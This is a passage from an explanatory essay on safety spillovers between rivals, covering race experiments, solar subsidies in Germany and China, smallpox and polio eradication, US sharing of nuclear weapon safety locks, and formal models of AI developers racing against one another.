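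An unsafe choice moved the company 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid 1.4 tokens more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development.

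Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose safe development more often if the maximum risk was 90% than if it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and the estimated effect was close to zero. One possible reason is that the difference in risk per unsafe choice was small compared with the prize. In a nine-round race, each unsafe choice adds about 7 percentage points to the risk of a setback at the lower maximum and 10 at the higher one, while a single unsafe round could win the 100-token prize against a rival who always played safe.

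A treatment added later had a maximum risk of 10%. Behaviour in it differed from behaviour in the other two treatments, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports fewer unsafe choices at 10% than at the higher risks, whereas the regression estimates and the discussion point to more.

The rival's most recent choice mattered more than the risk. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe development. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the title, that people took more risks when they fell behind, because the estimate is significant in only some specifications. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading either finding as cause and effect.

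In this experiment, one company's safe choice never makes the other's cheaper, so there is no cost spillover. There is no public good either, because the danger falls only on the company that takes the risk. The experiment gives some reason to think that people match a rival's carelessness, but it does not test whether they would become more careful if the rival's safety work lowered their own costs.

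### From students to governments

The players in these experiments are mostly students, who earned between €9 and €17 on average in the Tilburg and Milan experiments. Governments face far larger stakes, but this may matter less than how they make decisions. A student decides alone, while a minister answers to voters, firms and colleagues who want different things. Experiments can reproduce a little of this pressure. Bosetti and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by İriş, Lee and Tavoni in which groups appointed a delegate to decide for them. Contributions to a threshold public good fell, apparently because the delegates paid most attention to the lowest contribution that anyone in their group had proposed.

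The games also leave out much of what makes treaties difficult. Players in a group all have the same payoffs, whereas countries differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose. Members of the Milan coalition could not break their promise, but Bosetti and colleagues warn that short-sighted governments may well emit more than they pledge. The Tilburg and Milan experiments use neutral wording, so the players do not know that they represent polluting countries. This makes the comparison between treatments cleaner but may lower cooperation overall, so the differences between treatments are a better guide to policy than the absolute levels. The finding that sharing a technology makes a coalition smaller may well hold elsewhere, but the 89% of groups that crossed the Milan threshold without a coalition is not a forecast for the climate.

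Experimenters also guarantee the cost spillover. The students in Milan had a table showing exactly how much the clean project would improve with each new member, and they knew the improvement would be immediate. A government that subsidises an unproven technology does not know how far its price will fall or how soon other countries will be able to use it.

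## Field evidence: solar power and disease eradication

Germany began paying above-market prices for solar electricity without knowing how far its demand would bring down the price of panels. Between 2004 and 2019, the world price of panels fell by 91%. Solar power is therefore a good case for studying how one country's effort can make equipment cheaper for others. Disease eradication involves the other channel, in which a country that rids itself of a disease stops exporting it and so reduces the hazard other countries face. Neither case is an experiment, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the subsidies or the vaccination campaigns.

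### German subsidies and foreign buyers

Germany used feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owner of a solar installation a high price for its electricity. The tariffs raise demand for panels, and manufacturers that expect to sell more have more reason to invest in cutting their costs. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, estimated the size of this effect for 15 companies that together made about 70% of the world's conventional panels between 2010 and 2015.

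The companies' production costs are not public, so Gerarden had to infer them. Gerarden first measured how panel sales in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world responded to prices and subsidies, then derived each company's costs from its market share, assuming that companies with lower costs sell more. Gerarden next related these costs to energy conversion efficiency, the share of incoming sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. More efficient panels need less material for the same power, and anyone can measure their efficiency. Finally, Gerarden used the rate at which companies improved their panels to estimate that each improvement cost them about $109 million (confidence interval $56 million to $202 million).

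Gerarden used these estimates to simulate the industry without subsidies. If panel costs had still fallen as fast as they did, buyers would have installed 51% fewer panels over the six years. But lower demand would also have led manufacturers to innovate less, which raises the shortfall to 78%. Another simulation removed only Germany's subsidies. Buyers outside Germany accounted for 86% of the extra panels bought because German subsidies had spurred innovation.

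The 86% covers only the effect of innovation, not the panels Germans bought because of the tariff itself. It also differs from the spillover share λ. Panel makers sell much the same product everywhere, so a cheaper panel reaches buyers in every country. The share that goes abroad depends mainly on the size of foreign markets. In 2010 most of the extra panels went to Germans, but other markets then grew while Germany cut its tariffs.

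The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Gerarden reached 78% by assuming that all other cost reductions responded to subsidies in the same proportion as efficiency did, and called the result "somewhat speculative". The table shows how much this assumption affects the estimated benefits for 2010 to 2029 that buyers, makers and the environment worldwide would have lost without subsidies.

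| Assumed effect of removing all subsidies on makers' costs | Benefits lost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Efficiency improves more slowly | 77 |
| All cost reductions slow in the same proportion | 162 |

If subsidies affected costs only through efficiency, innovation would add just $2 billion to their benefits.

### Chinese subsidies

In China, city governments took the lead on solar power and subsidised makers as well as buyers. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, found 78 such subsidies in 43 of the country's 358 cities, the first in 2007. Cities that chose to subsidise solar power may already have differed from the rest, so the researchers compared them with a weighted mix of cities that never did. They chose the weights so that both groups had followed similar paths before the subsidies began, and estimated the effect as any gap that opened afterwards.

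Solar firms in the subsidised cities filed 64% more patents, or about 21.5 a year instead of 13.1 in the average city. The increase lasted at least 13 years. Patents are easy to obtain in China, but the result was similar when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited.

Production subsidies more than doubled patenting, while installation subsidies had no significant effect. A city that paid its residents to install panels got cleaner air but little new industry, because residents could buy panels made in other cities. German taxpayers also subsidized installation, on a larger scale, and many of the panels came from makers in other countries.

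Subsidies for solar manufacturers also helped firms in neighbouring cities. In July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues reported that solar firms in cities next to a subsidised one filed roughly 45% more patents. The knowledge these firms gained from their subsidised neighbours outweighed any business they lost to them. This is the closest the solar evidence comes to measuring how one government's spending affects firms in another jurisdiction, although the cities share a language, a legal system and a labour market.

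Banares-Sanchez and colleagues put these results into a model of the Chinese economy to find the effect on prices. They attribute between almost two-fifths and a half of the price fall to the cities' subsidies. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about $1.65 in benefits, and counting lower emissions from Chinese power stations raises the figure to $3.24. Most of the added benefit goes to other countries, since they share the climate. The calculation leaves out foreigners' savings from cheaper panels, which would raise the total further.

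If the $1.65 figure is right, China had reason to subsidise solar panels even without counting the benefits to the climate or to other countries. The figure is probably too high, though, because it counts the manufacturers' extra revenue as a benefit, even though some of the workers and materials would have earned something elsewhere.

Cheap Chinese panels may also have discouraged research abroad. In *The Power of Industrial Policy*, Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) found that solar firms outside China whose markets overlapped more with those of Chinese exporters filed fewer patents than less exposed firms from 2013 onwards. In their preliminary model, Chinese subsidies speed up the spread of solar power at first but can delay it in the long run, because they move research from more productive American scientists to less productive Chinese ones. The assumption that American scientists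 are more productive is doubtful today. According to a summary that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues published in March 2026, China wins almost half of the world records for solar cell efficiency, after winning none before 2005. They leave open how the subsidies affected the rest of the world.

### Learning, cheaper inputs and scale

Solar panels can get cheaper because manufacturers learn, materials get cheaper, factories grow or a government subsidizes them. Only some of these are spillovers from earlier effort. Forecasters often plot the price against the total number of panels ever made and treat the slope as the rate of learning, so anything else that lowered prices over the same years is counted as learning too.

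Gerarden compared makers with one another, holding other influences constant. The table shows how much lower a maker's cost was when its panels were 1% more efficient (for example, 15.15% instead of 15%).

| What the comparison holds constant | Fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4% |
| Price of polysilicon, the main material | 0.9% |
| Price of polysilicon and lasting differences between makers | 1.8% |
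| Everything that affected all makers in the same quarter | 0.2% |
| Everything that affected all makers in the same quarter, and lasting differences between makers | 0.3% |

Most of the apparent effect of efficiency in the first row disappears once the price of polysilicon is held constant, because polysilicon got cheaper while panels were improving. Depending on which of the other four rows is right, better efficiency explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in costs from 2010 to 2015.

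Gerarden also added each maker's capacity and past output, as stand-ins for scale and experience. This weakened the link between efficiency and cost in the simpler comparisons but made little difference to the strictest one. Allowing for trends specific to makers in China, where hidden subsidies might distort the estimated costs, barely changed the results.

The strictest comparisons probably understate learning. They best isolate a company's own innovation, but they exclude everything that lowered all makers' costs at the same time, which would include spillovers from knowledge that spread quickly through the industry.

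Banares-Sanchez and colleagues looked for evidence of learning in patents. They trained a program on about 3,300 solar patents that a researcher had sorted by hand, so it could identify improvements to the manufacturing process. Cities that subsidised production had more of these patents, as one would expect if firms learn by making things. In California, solar installers also learned from one another. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* presents several models of how their knowledge spread, and in all of them rivals' experience cut costs far more than a company's own did. Installers in the same state can learn from each other more easily than installers on different continents, so this is weaker evidence of spillovers between countries.

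### Prices and adoption in 2025 and 2026

A typical Chinese export panel cost $0.106 per watt in mid-November 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). Prices fell steeply between 2022 and 2025 and have since levelled off.

Some of that fall may not last. Solar panels were the most subsidised industrial product in the world between 2005 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Subsidies and the solar panel industry* (2026), and in 2024 Chinese makers had falling profits and heavy job losses. Foreign buyers save money whether panels are cheap because they cost less to make or because their makers are losing money. But makers cannot sell at a loss forever, and China's industry association has announced plans to cut production.

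Panels are also a small part of the cost of a solar plant. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* gives an average installed cost of $667 per kilowatt for 2025. At the November 2026 export price, panels account for about $106 of this, so even free panels would lower the cost of a plant by only about a sixth. Most of the rest depends on local conditions.

| | Cost of electricity from new solar plants in 2025 ($ per megawatt-hour) |
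|---|---|
| India | 35 |
| China | 36 |
| Brazil | 37 |
| World average | 44 |
| Germany | 65 |
| Central America and the Caribbean | 95 |

Brazil's figure was $184 in 2015. Germany paid for much of the early demand, but its solar power now costs nearly twice as much as Brazil's, partly because Germany gets less sun. The cost of borrowing is now the main obstacle in many markets, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Other countries' spending on panels does little to lower a poor country's interest rates.

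The world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, and IRENA puts China's share at close to two-thirds. That leaves roughly 170 gigawatts for the rest of the world, including many countries that did little to bring prices down. In September 2026, China exported 22 gigawatts of panels, mainly to the Middle East (Bhambhani 2026, *China's Solar Module Exports Rebound 45% In September 2026*). That region was not among the large early markets for solar power, which were Germany, Japan, China and the United States. Exports are an imperfect measure of adoption, because buyers can store panels or resell them.

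An analysis on the news site Reccessary estimates that the solar panels, batteries, electric cars and wind turbines that China exported in 2024 will avoid 220 million tons of carbon dioxide a year abroad. Making them produced a one-time 110 million tons.

### Whether governments responded to each other

These studies show that subsidies in one country lowered costs in others. They provide much less evidence on whether other governments then changed their own policies, which the slope of the best response describes. Most foreign buyers were households and companies looking for cheap electricity. Gerarden's simulation without German subsidies keeps every other country's subsidies as they were, so governments cannot react.

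The history of the subsidies is hard to interpret. Japan introduced its feed-in tariff after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, which gave it a reason to act unrelated to German spending. Germany lowered its tariffs from mid-2012, while panels were getting cheaper. It may have been leaving the work to others, or it may have been able to attract the same number of buyers with a smaller tariff. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a country that changed its subsidies for some unrelated reason, and a record of what other governments did next.

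Some governments have resisted the spillover. The United States put tariffs on imported solar panels, and manufacturers moved production to countries the tariffs did not cover. *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American manufacturers and the Treasury gained modestly, while American buyers and the environment lost more. Employment and wages in the domestic solar industry also fell. A country that sees another as a commercial rival may therefore reject cheaper ways to reduce a shared risk, even when doing so leaves it worse off.

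Researchers can simulate governments' responses where data on them are missing. *A Good Opening* (Bosetti and De Cian, 2011), a paper from the Italian research institute FEEM, uses a model of the world economy and climate in which the rich OECD countries cut emissions together and every other country does what suits it best. The other countries face the forces described in the leakage theory above: free-riding, cheaper fossil fuel and the spread of clean technology.

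When the OECD makes moderate cuts, in line with the pledges countries made at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, technology has the strongest effect on other countries and their emissions fall. When the OECD aims to halve its emissions between 2005 and 2050, the effect of cheaper fossil fuel outweighs that of technology. This comparison covers only how other countries react, not total emissions, so it doesn't show that deep cuts are a mistake. Bosetti and De Cian also find that developing countries free-ride less if they have credibly committed to join the cuts later, because they then avoid building coal plants they would soon regret.

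The simulation predates most of the fall in panel prices. More than 90% of the large renewable plants that opened in 2025 produced cheaper electricity than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant, so fossil fuel prices would now have to fall further to win buyers back. The balance between the two forces may have shifted towards technology since 2011, at least for electricity.

### Smallpox and the cost of staying disease-free

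A country without a disease still has to keep it out by vaccinating people who may never be exposed to it, and by tracing and isolating travellers who bring it in. When another country eliminates the disease, fewer infected travellers arrive, so the same level of protection costs less.

The United States had its last smallpox outbreak in 1949 but routinely vaccinated children until 1972. In the late 1960s, protecting against smallpox cost the country about $150 million a year, and the vaccine killed several Americans each year. Brazil, the last infected country in the Americas, had its final case in 1971. With the nearest source of infection gone, routine vaccination was no longer worth its risks.

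The World Health Organization's intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, of which the infected countries paid roughly two-thirds. Eradication is usually estimated to save more than $1 billion a year, so the world recovered its money within about four months. Two years of American savings would have paid for the whole campaign, so the United States could have gained by financing it alone. This makes smallpox an unusually easy case for cooperation.

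These figures show that eradication lowered costs everywhere, but not that one country's progress caused the next to try harder, because the World Health Organization was coordinating and helping to pay for every country's effort.

### Why others' progress can first discourage effort and then encourage it

As other countries reduce a disease, a country's own vaccination campaign becomes less useful for protecting against imported cases. But the campaign also becomes more likely to help complete eradication, after which every country can stop vaccinating.

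Suppose ten countries have a disease, and one is considering a campaign that would eliminate it at home. The campaign would prevent $20 million of illness from infections that start at home, and another $10 million for each other country still infected. If every country eliminates the disease, this country also saves $100 million by ending routine vaccination. Each other country still infected has an independent 50% chance of eliminating it.

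| Other countries still infected | Illness prevented ($ million) | Expected saving from ending vaccination ($ million) | Value of the campaign ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 6 | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| 3 | 50 | 13 | 63 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 120 |

As the number of other infected countries falls from nine to three, each elimination abroad makes a country's own campaign less valuable, so the countries' efforts are strategic substitutes. Below three, each elimination makes the campaign more valuable, so the efforts are strategic complements. If the campaign costs $75 million, a country would run it when six or more others are infected, or when at most one is, but not when two to five are. Eradication could therefore stall partway, although all ten countries would gain from finishing it.

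Expectations about other countries' success matter most near the end of an eradication effort. If one other country is still infected and has a 50% chance of success, the campaign is worth $80 million. If that chance is 10%, the campaign is worth $40 million, and the country would not pay for it. This resembles the tipping games in the treaty theory.

The last infected country has the most influence over the outcome. It would gain $120 million from its campaign, and the other nine would save $100 million each. If war or difficult terrain raised the cost to $200 million, the country would not pay for the campaign itself, although the world would gain $1,020 million. The other nine would then benefit from paying for it, and the last country could demand more than its costs.

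### Polio in 2026

Wild polio remains endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026).

| | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 31 | 12 (by 4 December) |
| Afghanistan | 21 | 42 (by 23 October) |
| Both | 52 | 54 |

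Pakistan's progress has not brought the world closer to eradication, because Afghanistan's cases have doubled. Afghan officials blame the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). If they are right, each country's infections make the other's task harder. Their explanation is plausible but hard to check, and they have an interest in placing the cause across the border.

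Preventing the last few cases of polio is expensive. Pakistan plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children between 12 and 18 December 2026, in its third nationwide campaign of the year, although it has had 12 cases. The campaigns are not wasteful, because there would be many more cases without them, but Pakistan has to repeat them for as long as the virus circulates on either side of its border with Afghanistan. Other countries also keep vaccinating against a disease that most of them have not seen for decades. Their savings from eradication would arrive more slowly than with smallpox, because the oral polio vaccine contains a live virus that can occasionally mutate and cause outbreaks.

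Afghanistan and Pakistan are timing their polio vaccination campaigns for the same week, according to BolNews' *New Polio Case Confirmed in Bannu* (2026). This makes sense if their efforts are complements, because simultaneous campaigns are less likely to miss children who cross the border. But it is weak evidence that either government is responding strategically to the other, because an international eradication programme has long worked with both.

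Insecurity and misinformation constrain vaccination, as do money and vaccine supply. Four of Pakistan's 12 cases were in Bannu, a north-western district where security restrictions keep vaccinators away from some children. In November, suspected militants killed two police officers who were guarding a vaccination team in the region. Some hard-line clerics and militants also spread the false claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Foreign donors can pay for all the doses and vaccinators' wages, but the remaining cases are concentrated where vaccinators cannot safely go.

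## Archival evidence: sharing nuclear weapon safety technology

German taxpayers unintentionally made solar panels cheaper for other countries, but a government can also lower a rival's costs on purpose. It may have good reason to do so when the shared risk is a nuclear accident. An accidental detonation or a launch by a rogue officer could kill people in other countries and start a war, so each nuclear state is safer when its rivals keep their weapons under control.

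The United States has had to decide several times whether to share its nuclear weapon safety technology with countries it distrusted. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied four of these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using interviews and archives.

### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Early versions resembled a combination padlock. Later ones are built deep into the warhead's electronics and can disable the warhead after too many wrong guesses.

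Sensors keep the weapon's firing circuit open until they detect conditions that only real use produces, such as the sustained acceleration of a missile launch. An accident such as a storeroom fire or a fall from a lorry does not produce those conditions, so the weapon stays unarmed.

Even the United States was slow to put locks on all its nuclear weapons. The US Navy added coded devices to its submarine-launched Trident missiles only in the late 1990s, after a review that ended in 1992, according to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025).

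The idea of a coded lock is easy to explain, but a lock that a skilled thief cannot bypass is much harder to share. Its designers have to build it into the weapon, so explaining it can reveal how the weapon works. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten, because engineers acquire it by building, testing and dismantling weapons. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* recounts that a Russian engineer told American and Russian experts at a workshop in 2000 that nuclear weapons "stink when taken apart". People tend to pass on such knowledge in person.

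### The four cases

Ding chose cases that differ both in the complexity of the technology and in whether the United States shared it.

| Country | Period | Technology | Working relations between weapons scientists | Did the US share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Not needed | Yes |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Too weak | No |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Too weak | No |
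| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Yes |

Ding finds that US officials thought sharing was worthwhile in all four cases, so that belief cannot explain why they helped only two of the countries. Ding explains the difference by arguing that sharing complex technology requires scientists who know and trust each other well enough to pass on unwritten know-how without exposing weapon secrets.

In the Soviet case, American officials could describe the basic methods openly. In December 1962, for example, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, spoke about US safeguards at a conference in Michigan. Soviet engineers could understand the principle without visiting an American laboratory.

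The Russian case depended on personal contact. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviet side worried that the measuring cables would pick up signals that revealed secrets, but could not easily explain this without giving the secrets away. The scientists solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. Evgeny Avrorin, a Russian weapons scientist, tells this story in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) and says that the tests taught both sides to work at the edge of what was secret.

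Cooperation on warheads grew from there. In 1992, the two sides began designing containers that would protect the nuclear cores of warheads in a crash or fire. By the end of September 1993, American laboratories were running 40 safety and security projects with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total, although the governments had not yet agreed on any formal exchange about warheads. Rodion Voznyuk, another Russian participant, recalls that the meetings showed security officials that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

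Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only three rounds. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) commits the two countries to making warheads safer "through the exchange of accumulated experience", which is close to a definition of know-how.

China asked for coded locks long before Ding's case begins. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's test site in 1982 and brought the request back to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

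Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried again in 1994 with a proposal that included warhead safety. China appeared to have much to gain, because its warheads apparently lacked both explosives that resist accidental detonation and a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point. But the State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The American scientists lost the close ties they had built with China's weapon designers. In 1999, a congressional committee accused China in the Cox Report of stealing warhead designs, and China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years.

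Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and its scientists had no comparable history of working with American scientists. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had withheld coded locks. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

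### How institutions affect the spillover share

The research models above treat the spillover share λ either as fixed or as something the recipient can raise by spending money. In the nuclear cases, both sides had to raise it together, over years of meetings. λ also differed between technologies. A speech could give a rival almost all of the basic idea of a lock but very little of a complex design.

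A supplier also cares about which weapon secrets leak along with the safety knowledge. Suppose it would gain 10 if all of its safety knowledge reached a rival, and lose 20 if all of its related weapon secrets did. An exchange between strangers might convey 10% of the safety knowledge and 20% of the secrets, leaving the supplier worse off by 3. An exchange between scientists who have learned what they can and cannot discuss might convey 60% of the safety knowledge and 5% of the secrets, leaving it better off by 5. The supplier wants its rival to have safer weapons in both cases but shares only in the second, which is how Ding's officials could consistently favour sharing without doing it.

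Knowledge that makes nuclear weapons safer may be hard to separate from knowledge that makes them smaller or more powerful. Hecker believes that China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in the details of particular weapons. A country that learns to run a better laboratory can use it for either purpose. Close relations might therefore spread more of both kinds of knowledge.

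### Politics, money and the treaty

Domestic politics is a rival explanation, since helping an adversary with its nuclear weapons can do a president serious political damage. For example, between 2003 and 2006, Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, favoured resuming contact between American and Chinese laboratories. A Chinese general insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree only that it had been legal, and the laboratories never resumed the programme.

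Political decisions weakened the relationships between Chinese and American weapons scientists, which complicates Ding's explanation. The scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade when Washington narrowed their programme. If politics determined both how close they could become and whether the United States shared its technology, their relationships were only an intermediate step between politics and the decision on sharing.

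The Russian record gives Ding more support. American scientists had the State Department's permission to hold seminars, but they started dozens of projects while the US government was still deciding what it wanted. Their success made an agreement easier to reach. But political support also helped. Rady Ilkaev, who led much of the Russian side's work, says approval from both countries' top leaders removed most bureaucratic obstacles.

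Russia also needed money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a Russian weapons institute, admits that his colleagues were at first motivated by curiosity and material interest, because even modest contracts helped a great deal. Voznyuk denies that money was the main reason, but it may still have made Russian institutes more willing to accept the visits and questions that built trust. Neither China nor Pakistan was in the same position.

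Another objection to sharing is that it could encourage more countries to seek nuclear weapons, because the prospect of help with safety makes building a bomb cheaper and more respectable. This concern is strongest for Pakistan, which the Nonproliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. It does little to explain the Chinese case. The treaty recognises both China and Russia because they tested weapons before 1967, and it did not prevent the 1994 agreement with Russia. Washington did have a related worry, however, because it suspected China of links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

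### Whether safer weapons invite greater risks

A government with safer weapons may take more risks with them. It might keep more warheads mounted on missiles or send them to distant bases because it fears theft and accidents less. A country that shares its weapon locks could then end up in more danger.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival keeps 100 weapons ready to fire. Each year, each weapon has a 5 in a million chance of an accidental or unauthorised explosion, and a 2 in a million chance that a leader orders its launch by mistake, perhaps after a false alarm. Locks and sensors cut the first risk to 1 in a million but leave the second unchanged, because a leader who gives a mistaken order also has the code.

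| | Chance per weapon, per million | Total for 100 weapons, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Without locks and sensors | 7 | 700 |
| With locks and sensors | 3 | 300 |

The total danger would exceed its original level only if the rival kept more than 233 weapons ready. If mistaken orders were impossible, the threshold would be 500. The objection is therefore more serious when most of the danger comes from mistaken orders from the top, which locks cannot prevent.

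Whether locks lead a country to take new risks also depends on how it keeps its weapons safe without them. The Soviet Union and the United States already had large forces on alert, so locks gave them little reason to take new risks. China relied on strict handling rules in 1994, and Pakistan could store warheads apart from missiles. With locks, either country might have relaxed these precautions.

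But withholding the locks does not guarantee caution. In a revised version of the same paper, Hecker (2026) describes China's move from a small, simple force to a larger one with greater readiness, and puts its arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads. China expanded without American locks, so other motives must have been enough. We cannot know whether locks would have led it to expand sooner.

### What four cases can establish

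The cases show that wanting a rival to be safer does not always lead a government to help. One well-documented refusal would be enough to establish this, and Ding documents two. The cases are weaker evidence that working relations made the difference, because both times the United States shared its technology it was dealing with Moscow, and both refusals involved other governments.

The table therefore fits equally well with a simpler rule, that the United States shares only with a nuclear equal. This rule is plausible. By the time testing stopped, the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, so American scientists had more to learn from Russian scientists than from Chinese ones. Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister, told the roundtable that there would have been suspicion if only one side had benefited.

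The evidence within each case, such as what officials wrote and remember, is the best way to choose between these explanations, but it has its own bias. Much of the testimony comes from scientists who took part in the exchanges and are proud of them, and they may give friendship among scientists more credit than a diplomat would. Hecker is also an advocate who thinks cooperation with China was the right policy. That makes Hecker's evidence on how politics damaged the relationships more convincing in one respect, because someone who believes in scientific contact has no obvious reason to understate its power.

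Ding also measures whether the United States shared a technology, which does not show whether the other country became safer. Berghofer notes that nuclear states publish very little about their safeguards. China claimed to have demonstrated safer explosives in its last nuclear test in 1996, without an American programme to help it with warhead safety. American help might have made that progress cheaper or faster, but nobody outside China can measure by how much.

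Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories have worked together since 1992. Hecker reviewed Russian publications and found much joint science but little mention of weapon safety or security. Close relations may therefore not be enough for countries to share safety technology if the scientists or their governments prefer to work on something else. But the publications may omit the most sensitive work. In 1994, Hecker and colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with coded locks. If so, China got from Russia the help that the United States had refused.

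American and Chinese experts still meet unofficially. In July 2026, a group met near Beijing at a nuclear security centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says that rivalry has derailed official talks. Such meetings may matter beyond nuclear weapons, since RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the history of coded locks as a reason for experts on artificial intelligence to start talking early. The meetings keep experts acquainted, but without government permission the experts cannot recreate the joint projects through which Russian and American engineers learned what they could safely tell each other.

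## Models of rival AI developers

AI developers face a problem much like the one American officials faced with nuclear locks. A rival's accident could harm them, but helping the rival with safety might also help it win. Economists and political scientists have built many formal models of this rivalry since 2016. In nearly all of them, a disaster would hurt every developer, so each gains when the others are careful. Few of the models include the possibility that one developer's safety work makes another's cheaper.

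### Safety that costs speed

Models of rival AI developers start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team's payoff is 1 minus the enmity between the teams, which measures how much a team minds losing.

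Suppose two teams know each other's skill, team A leads team B by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can win with a level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting A win would give B only 0.3 (a 60% chance of a payoff of 0.5), so B undercuts A. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where B would get 0.2 whether it undercuts A or lets A win. The chance of disaster is then 60%. With an enmity of 1, A would have to lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

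In this model, each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit, whatever the other team does, so there is no cost spillover. But a team can choose more safety when its rival is more careful, because it can still win. Safety efforts can therefore be strategic complements without a cost spillover, as emission cuts were in Besley and Dixit's model. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity increase the danger, and that it can also grow when teams know more about each other's skill.

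*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models how the number of competing firms affects the risk of disaster (summarised in UChicago Harris 2026). Firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts a larger share to speed, so AI arrives sooner and a disaster becomes more likely. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off, because dropping out would give up the chance of winning without protecting them from a disaster.

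A firm can improve matters by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals then slow down too. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), however, rivals slow down only part of the way, and they might not slow down at all if the prize were different.

In Gan's example, three labs each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, while leaving the labs free to race, would cut the chance only to 54%. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that more safety work does much less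 when nothing limits speed.

### Safety that improves for everyone

Safety research can also advance without either rival paying for it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would choose to let safety research catch up with their capabilities. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

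"Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. The table shows when the firms race and when they pace. It uses profit figures from Fudenberg and Koh's examples and assumes that the danger, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm passes the threshold.

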